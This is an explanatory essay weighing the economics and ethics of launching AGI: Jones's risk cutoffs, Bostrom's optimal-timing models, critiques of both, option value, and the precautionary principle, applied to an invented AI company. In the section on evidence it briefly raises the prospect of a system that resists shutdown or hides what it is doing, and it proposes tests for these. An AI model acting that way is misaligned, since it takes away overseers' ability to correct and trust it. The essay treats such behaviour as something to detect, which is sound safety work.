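The simple model overstates the benefits of AI because its economy doesn't grow while AI is switched off, whereas American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones's richer model includes this growth and also allows AI to lengthen lives. In this model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a one-time risk δ, at the start, of killing everyone.

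Let U be the total wellbeing that people can expect, with later years discounted. Going ahead is better if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The two are equal at

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still justified under this method. Jones assumes that without AI there would be 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He discounts the future at 1% a year, on top of the chance of dying. His cutoffs are as follows.

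| What AI brings if people survive it | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

In the column for γ = 2, living longer matters much more than infinite wealth. A year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, even with infinite consumption. Without AI, the discounted years add up to 325 per person. Growth of 10% raises the total to 342, and unlimited consumption raises it to its limit of 350. Halving the death rate raises that limit by adding more years, each worth at least 6. With the ordinary 2% growth and no other benefit, halved mortality would bring the total to 438 and justify a risk of about 26%. Jones explains that longer life and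 extinction are "in the same units" because both change a person's chance of being alive next year.

Even if AI reduced the death rate by only a tenth, the same formula would give a cutoff of 9.7% with γ = 2, about twice the cutoff for growth alone.

The invented company's reviewers put the risk of extinction between 0.5% and 10%. If the system brings only growth and γ is 2, the cutoff is 4.9%, so the company passes on the lowest estimate and fails on the highest. The result also depends on which average is used, because the geometric mean of 2.2% is below the cutoff and the ordinary average of 5.25% is above it. With γ = 3, the company fails on both averages. If the system also halves the death rate, the company passes on every estimate in the range.

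The company therefore has a strong incentive to promise cures, and the assessor should examine that promise more closely than any other. A delay in the cures lowers the cutoff only modestly. If the death rate fell only after 20 years of trials and approvals, the cutoff with γ = 2 would still be about 23%. The baseline, meaning what would happen without AGI, matters far more. Suppose that narrower AI systems, with no risk of extinction, could halve the death rate as soon as AGI could. U(without AI) then rises to 438, AGI's only added benefit is faster growth, and the cutoff drops from 29% to about 4%. Similarly, if a rival would build AGI anyway, the benefits and risks of the rival's AGI belong in U(without AI).

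### Whose lives count

The cutoff also depends on whether the assessor counts people who may never be born. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the decision matter. In practice this comes close to counting only people alive now, because a decision as large as building AGI would change who meets whom and which children they have. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, so extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives.

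Everyone alive today will eventually die even without AGI, so for them a large risk of dying from AGI can be worth taking if success would greatly postpone their deaths. Jones's model includes future births, but his formula gives the same cutoffs for a fixed group of living people who discount their own future at 1% a year. If they did not discount it, the cutoff with γ = 2 would be 3.5% for growth alone and 52% for growth with half the death rate. Nick Bostrom also takes the standpoint of existing people in his model of when to build superintelligence.

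The impersonal view lowers the cutoff when AI only makes people richer. As Jones gives more weight to the future, the risk worth taking even for unlimited consumption falls towards zero, because an endless future is at stake and infinite wealth adds only a finite amount of wellbeing to each year of it. But when AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the cutoff, from 30% to 91% with γ = 2, because future generations would also live longer and more people would be alive at any time. Jones checks that this does not depend on endless population growth. If the number of births stays the same and life expectancy doubles, the population doubles, and someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should accept a risk of up to 50%.

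That result assumes that people would never find another way to live longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has 20,000 years left and that safe AGI would double the population by doubling lifespans. If ordinary medicine would do the same a century later, AGI adds only one century of doubled population. The impersonal cutoff is then 0.25%, below even the lowest estimate for the invented company. The later treatment would come too late for people alive now, so their cutoff stays near 50%.

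The two views therefore differ most when AGI would bring forward something that humanity would get eventually. In other cases they lead to the same conclusion. For example, if the invented company's system would make people richer but not healthier, and the risk really is 10%, the system isn't worth the risk under either view for any γ of 2 or more.

### One person's limit and many releases

Some people skip the modelling and ask themselves what risk they would accept. In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. This figure is not directly comparable with Jones's cutoffs, which weigh the risk against gains in income and years of life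 rather than knowledge.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the risk he would accept, although many readers had taken it for a forecast. He then estimated the risk he expected at around 2% as well. He thought it at least as likely that the AI race would play a central part in saving humanity. Under the cutoff formula, an AI that removed a 2% risk of extinction from other causes would justify a 2% risk of its own, even if it brought no other benefit.

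Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's releases too. At 2% each, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49% (0.98^35). To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%.

The multiplication assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the danger depends mainly on whether a common training method works, surviving the early releases is some evidence that the later ones are safer. But later systems will be more capable, so a good record with weaker ones may be only weak evidence of their safety.

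Later systems would also bring smaller benefits, because once people have 10% growth and half the death rate, there is much less left to gain. By Jones's formula with γ = 2, a second system that then brought unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 1.9%, compared with 29% for the first. The invented company plans a system that will help design its successor, so its reviewers should set a risk limit for the whole series and subtract each release's risk from what remains.

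### How far to trust the result

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and uses them to show which assumptions matter. He does not offer his cutoffs as an answer to whether society should shut AI down. Other people's estimates are not always better founded. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had reached his 2% by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might. The invented company's range of 0.5% to 10% happens to have the same geometric mean. Aaronson's range spans a factor of 500 and the company's a factor of 20, a difference that the mean alone does not show.

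The growth rate is also doubtful. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, will limit economic growth. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. In one of his illustrative calculations, summarised in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise total output by 19%. Replacing 10% growth with a 19% rise in consumption would lower the cutoff with γ = 2 from 4.9% to about 1.2%, even if the whole gain came at once.

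Weak links do not slow the harms in the same way, because an attacker needs to break only one, such as an electricity grid or a virology laboratory. In a June 2026 interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Jones described simulations in which growth eventually passes 30% a year but the acceleration is barely noticeable for about 75 years. The slow pace reassured him at first, but he then realised that "the bad can happen very quickly", which left him more worried than he had been a year earlier.

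A different problem arises when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If the assessor also counts the 10¹⁶ people whom Bostrom conservatively estimates could live on Earth in future, the expected toll rises to ten billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can still produce an expected toll in the trillions. Häggström points out that crossing a street probably has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, so taking the calculation literally would rule out even everyday actions.

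The difficulty resembles Pascal's Wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven should outweigh any earthly cost. Decision theorists have not agreed on a solution. Ignoring every probability below some threshold would let a dangerous programme through piece by piece, as with the 200 papers and experiments. Häggström takes the 8,000 expected deaths seriously but does not treat them as enough to prohibit the release. He also thinks that arguing about the distant future is an impractical distraction when AI may kill people who are alive now.

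Vast benefits can distort the calculation just as badly. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite value, so under Jones's formula a chance of it justifies any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility (γ = 1) for AGI, where someone can always imagine a larger benefit.

None of this excuses the hypothetical company. Its lowest risk estimate is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times one in a million. Applied to people alive today, that means 40 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting people who might one day live in distant galaxies.

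Expected-value calculations can also leave out what is distinctive about extinction. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike, which could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk. The survivors of a disaster that killed 800 million people could grieve, rebuild and raise children, but extinction would leave nobody to do so, and whatever people had hoped to pass on would be lost.

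An assessor can include this judgement by deciding how many times worse extinction is than the same expected number of separate deaths, and dividing the cutoff by that number. If extinction is five times worse, a cutoff of 29% becomes 5.8%, and one of 4.9% becomes about 1%. The assessor cannot derive this number from economics, and so should publish it and say who chose it.

So many of the inputs are disputed that it would be a mistake to approve the invented company just because 2.2% is less than 4.9%. The calculation is more useful for showing which claims the verdict depends on. In this case, they are whether the system will lengthen lives, whether something safer could do the same, and whether the risk is nearer 0.5% or 10%. If the assessor cannot narrow that range, the rules for unknown probabilities are a better guide than a misleading average.

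### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk below the cutoff may still be too high if someone could reduce it cheaply. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of national output each year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output through reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

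In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If the risk is 1%, a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and 1% more spending reduces the risk by only 0.01% of its size, the best ratio is still 1.8%.

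In his main case, he is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. He assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending one full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the lowest estimate for the invented company, the best share is still 8.3%, which lowers the risk to 0.39%.

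These figures give no weight to future generations, so someone who holds a person-affecting view can use them. If the assessor also counts as many future people as there are people alive today, the share in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

The inputs are again uncertain, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best share averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. One percent would be more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to Gilson (2026). In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls a smaller sum, $100 billion (a third of 1% of American output), easy to justify.

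In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did too little to reduce it. Nobody has reliable figures for how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. The invented company should therefore have to report the size of its safety budget and show what the spending has achieved, for example by testing the system before and after each new safeguard.

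## Calculating how long to wait

Jones's cutoffs compare using AI with never using it, but a system that is too dangerous to launch this year may be safe enough in five years. If safety research is making progress, an assessor who asks only whether to launch might approve a system that a short delay would have made much safer, or permanently reject one that only needed more work. Asking when to launch avoids both mistakes. It also takes into account the main harm of delay, which is that some people will die while they wait.

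In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the best date. He takes the person-affecting view, counting only people alive today. He had considered this view before. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, notes that it favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

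### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him within months. He might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

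The comparison works better for individuals than for humanity. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, but humanity can outlive them, as it has outlived every earlier generation. A heart patient also risks only his own life, and decides for himself.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

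(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success would extend the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit is 33%. These limits are mostly far above Jones's because 1,400 years is 35 times the present remaining lifespan, whereas Jones assumed that life expectancy would at most double.

In general, launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after AGI is twice as good, the 33% limit rises to 67%, but the 97% limit rises only to about 99%.

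The hypothetical company, with its 0.5% to 10% risk of extinction, easily passes all these tests. But passing them shows only that launching now is better than never launching, and the company could also launch later.

### What another year of waiting buys

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion g each year. Each further year of waiting therefore removes some of the danger from AI but exposes everyone to another year of ordinary mortality. The best time to launch is when these balance, which happens when the risk has fallen to

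p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the initial risk p₀ is above p*, the best wait is ln(p₀/p*) / r years. If it is below p*, the best choice is to launch at once. The paper's results include the following.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
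| 50% | no wait | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | no wait | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, waiting reduces it so little that existing people live longest on average if the launch is immediate. If it falls by 90% a year, less than two years of waiting removes nearly all of it. The longest waits are justified when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to remove most of the risk soon.

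Suppose the invented company's risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. The launch level p* is 18.6%, so the company should launch at once. If the risk instead halves each year, p* is 3.4% and the company should wait about 19 months.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets that rate at 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. This rate is lower because most people are not yet old. With 0.8% in the formula, p* falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The company with a 10% risk should then wait about four years instead of launching at once, or somewhat less than four years because the population would age in the meantime.

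### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then supposes that people discount each future year by 3%. This makes the centuries they might gain count for much less, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully, so the best wait gets longer. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

A better life after AGI shortens the wait. If life becomes twice as good, the wait falls from 29 years back to zero. When the improvement is large enough, even discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.

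Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching however high the risk, because people can usually improve their chance of reaching it by waiting a little. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that halves every year, launching immediately is never the best choice if the risk is above about 7%. A company facing a 10% risk should therefore wait about five months, however good the future it promises.

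Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately, which suggests that they value additional years less as their lives get longer. Using a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, he finds somewhat longer waits. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even so, launching at the time his model calculates as optimal for these cautious people has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

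### A pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

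In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. It falls by almost half over the first two periods. If the risk starts at 1%, it is best not to pause. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

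Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before using it widely. In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years and the risk starts at 20%. Existing people then do best if developers somehow build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice to hurry is dangerous if developers skip the pause. In that scenario, if they hurry and then pause before launching, the risk is about 10.5%. If they hurry and don't pause, it is the full 20%, which is worse than the 15.5% from taking the normal five years without a pause. Nobody has measured the expected burst of progress, and it depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system without losing control of it.

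The invented company would have to pause at the end of month 18, before wide internal use begins. Researchers could use the system for safety work under close supervision, but not for the company's general research.

The best length of pause also depends on the death rate during it. If weaker AI made war or biological attacks more likely and so doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk would drop from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Better medicine would lower the death rate and so favor a longer pause. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see it.

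### Letting tests set the date

Nobody knows the starting risk, so Bostrom's last model replaces the fixed date with a rule for responding to evidence. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% has a 30% chance of failing a test. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses whether to launch or continue working.

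In the scenario where AGI is available now, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress after the first 1.3 years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, though the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better on average in both cases, because systems launch early if they keep passing tests and late if they keep failing them.

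Such tests are better at exposing a terrible system than at certifying a good one. Suppose the invented company's reviewers think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%. One pass raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 52.5%, and five passes raise it to about 62%. A single failure raises the probability of the higher figure to 95%. The company should not treat a few passes as proof of safety, and it should agree before testing begins that a failure will stop the launch. Bostrom notes that testing is of little use if decision-makers will not or cannot act on the results.

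### Whose interests the calculation leaves out

Bostrom acknowledges several of the limits. He leaves out future generations, digital minds and other matters he calls "arcane". His simple model uses an average, although the old, sick and poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst off would usually bring the launch date forward. He also warns that nobody fully controls the date and that a badly designed pause could backfire, so his results do not by themselves support any policy.

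Leaving out future generations greatly changes the best waiting time. If the only goal is for humanity to survive, deaths from old age no longer count against waiting, but other extinction threats do. If those threats amount to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), extinction rates replace the two death rates in the formula, with m₀ at 0.001 and m₁ at zero. If the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then 22 years, compared with zero in Bostrom's simple model for existing people.

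In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that many living people, including himself, care about those generations, and that Bostrom's model ignores this. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's assumption that people care mainly about the length and quality of their lives also needs evidence. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate test.

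Readers made similar objections in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that they want to live in a world they understand. He added that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis and still make his own decision, and that concern for children favours delay but is offset by concern for ageing parents. Another reader pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everyone's future on slim chances of immortality.

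Defenders answered that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. That is probably true, but even a limited concern for the future changes the result. In Bostrom's simple model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is eight months, with an 18.6% risk at launch. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 11 years and reduce the risk to 6.4%. The sacrifice would be very uneven, though, because under the model's high death rate about a quarter of them would die during the wait.

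Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably end humanity. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, that he never meant it as an acceptable risk, and that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are fair, but they mean that nobody should cite the 97% as a reason to launch.

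Kulveit expects people to quote the paper to support a vague sense that AI should speed up, and Häggström dreads policymakers getting hold of it. Both think it invites a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom says clearly, both at the start and in his conclusion, that he is considering only existing people, and he told the forum that he does not endorse that view all things considered. But the worry is reasonable, because the surgery analogy and "swift to harbor" are easy to repeat without mentioning the restriction to existing people.

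### The value of keeping the choice open

An irreversible choice needs a stronger case than one that people can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why with the example of developing a wild area. People who build now cannot restore the wilderness later, but if they wait, they may learn that it is worth more than they thought, and they can still build if it isn't. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for people who do not mind risk. In the same year Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often.

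Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe launch is worth 100, an unsafe one costs 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe. Launching now is worth 45 on average (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000), so it looks better than never launching. Now suppose that a year's delay reduces the benefit to 90 but allows tests that show for certain whether the system is safe. Waiting is worth 85.5 (0.95 × 90), because the company can cancel an unsafe launch. If the tests catch only half of unsafe systems, and never fail a safe one, waiting is still worth 60.5. Waiting is worse than launching now only if the tests catch fewer than about a fifth of unsafe systems.

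The argument therefore supports waiting only when people expect to learn something and will still be able to act on it. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, since people who die in the meantime cannot benefit from a later launch. A rival may also launch first and take away the choice the company was trying to preserve.

The invented company has the most to gain from waiting at the end of month 18, when it can test a finished system that has not yet begun to design its successor.

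## Applying precaution when probabilities are unknown

Every cutoff and waiting time so far has depended on a probability of catastrophe. For the invented company, the reviewers' range of 0.5% to 10% is wide enough to reverse the verdict, and opinion outside the company is even more divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) notes that critics thought the survey's framing was biased towards alarm. He also describes a November 2026 lecture in which Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, declined to give a number. Christiano said the risk was credible enough to prepare for, whether the chance was 5%, 50% or 90%. The precautionary principle is meant for cases like this,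 where waiting for a reliable number could mean acting too late.

### What the principle requires

Most discussions start from two statements made in the 1990s. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against them.

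In January 1998, 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a bolder version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also requires the decision to be open and democratic and to consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

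| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the possible harm must be | Serious or irreversible | Any harm to health or the environment |
| How much evidence is needed | Less than full certainty, with no minimum | Less than full proof of cause and effect, with no minimum |
| What people must do | Not postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Not stated | Whoever proposes the activity |

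Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* treats the harm, the evidence and the response as adjustable parts of the principle. One version might ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm. Another might require a substitute, where one is feasible, if there is some scientific evidence of such harm. People who argue about the precautionary principle are often defending and attacking different versions of it.

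The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* classes the Rio wording as weaker than Wingspread's, because Rio says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, whereas Wingspread says that people should act. Regulators often disregarded the dangers of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. This history counts against critics who call the weak version trivial because no reasonable person would insist on complete certainty. The weak version would stop the invented company from refusing a cheap safeguard because the danger is unproven, while the strong version would require it to adopt safeguards and also make the case for going ahead.

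Some philosophers think the precautionary principle should guide what people believe instead of what they do. They would give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety, an idea that goes back to Hans Jonas. Critics reply that consistently discounting evidence from one side will distort people's picture of the world. A common compromise is to let regulators, whose job is to prevent harm, lean towards caution while scientists continue to weigh the evidence evenly. The philosopher Per Sandin proposes the simpler rule of doing what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. This rule works best where people have experience of similar dangers, but they have little experience of anything like AGI.

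### How much evidence is enough?

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, accepts that AI could do enough harm to trigger the precautionary principle. But it doubts that there is enough evidence, because experts disagree so strongly about the dangers and benefits, and concludes that the principle is probably not much help. This comes close to requiring expert agreement, although the principle is meant to guide action before experts agree. Some minimum standard is still needed, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would count. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat should be plausible, meaning supported by scientific arguments such as a precedent or a close analogy. An assessor can judge plausibility without estimating the threat's probability.

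A precautionary rule that sets a minimum probability can be as hard to apply as the calculation it was supposed to replace. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, shows this for the possible welfare of AI systems. Some philosophers would protect any AI whose chance of being sentient is above some threshold, but estimates of that chance are so unreliable that nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. He suggests asking an easier question, which is whether the system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it doesn't, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious.

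The same approach could help with the risk of extinction. Reviewers cannot tell whether the invented company's system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but they can find out whether an unfinished version resists being shut down or hides what it is doing. They can therefore apply a rule that depends on those findings.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the estimated risk is 0.5% to 10%, the company can go ahead when critics have to prove that its system is dangerous, but not when the company has to prove that it is safe. Full proof of safety is impossible in any case. Henry reports that Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that such work can show that a model has bad aims, but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

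Whoever assigns the burden of proof must therefore also say what would meet it. Steel describes an old argument in the philosophy of science that this is partly a moral choice, because it depends on which mistake would be worse. For the invented company, a convincing plan might be enough to start training. Before wide internal use begins in month 19, the company should have to show much more, including that its staff can reliably shut the system down and that outside testers could not get past its safeguards. The assessor should set these requirements before seeing any results, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

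### Sunstein's objection

The best-known criticism comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who rejects the strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because it leads "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. If a risk of many deaths is enough to forbid an action, the invented company must not launch its system, because the system might kill everyone. But the government must not stop the launch either, because people might die of diseases the system would have cured. A short pause is forbidden too, since some patients would die during it and the system might still be dangerous afterwards.

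Sunstein suspects that people fail to notice this because they pay more attention to what a new technology might take from them than to what they would miss without it. He also thinks they trust natural things too much, citing tobacco as an example. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he allows that the precautionary principle might still do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

Steel examines several replies and finds them inadequate. Requiring a minimum of evidence for a harm does not help when the evidence for the precaution's side effects also meets that minimum. Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics against infection without considering that they may breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible harm just because it is not the one people had in mind. Others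 argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a government that bans something is also acting, so it would have caused any deaths that result from the ban.

### Three rules, three verdicts

One way to avoid paralysis is to compare options by their possible harms instead of forbidding every option that could cause harm. Decision theorists have developed rules for making such comparisons without probabilities.

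Suppose the invented company can launch its system now, delay the launch for safety work, or never launch. The system may be safe, have a danger that the safety work would remove, or have a danger that the work would not remove. The scores below are invented, and 0 means extinction.

| | Safe | Danger that delay removes | Danger that delay does not remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
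| Delay | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Never | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Proceeding and delaying can both end in extinction, while never launching always scores 40, so under this rule the company should never launch.

The minimax regret rule compares each result with the best one available in the same state. If delay would remove the danger, a company that proceeds gets 0 when it could have had 80, so its regret is 80.

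| | Safe | Danger that delay removes | Danger that delay does not remove | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Delay | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Never | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Delay has the smallest maximum regret, so under this rule the company should delay.

Now suppose someone supplies probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% for the three states. Proceeding scores 90 on average, delaying 76 and never launching 40, so the company should proceed. With these scores, proceeding beats delaying only if the system is more than four times as likely to be safe as to have a danger that delay would remove.

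The rules give different answers from the same scores, and supporters of precaution disagree about which one to use. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the animals that drink from it. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because treating it risks the worst outcome, a dead lake and poisoned animals. Minimax regret favors treating it, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved would be the bigger mistake. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the cautious choice, but Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

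Both rules have awkward features. Under maximin, the company should never launch even if never launching scored 1 instead of 40, because 1 is still better than extinction. Under minimax regret, removing one option can change how the others compare. If a law banned proceeding at once, delaying and never launching would both have a maximum regret of 40, and the rule would no longer favour delay, although neither option had changed.

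An assessor can also give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this approach and argues that a wish to avoid bad outcomes, which applies even when the probabilities are known, is a better reason for it than a dislike of unknown probabilities. One version ranks each option by a weighted average of its worst score and its expected value. With the probabilities above, never launching ranks first if the worst case gets more than about 56% of the weight, and proceeding ranks first if it gets less. Delay never ranks first, because its worst case is as bad as that of proceeding and its expected value is lower.

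### When to plan for the worst

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

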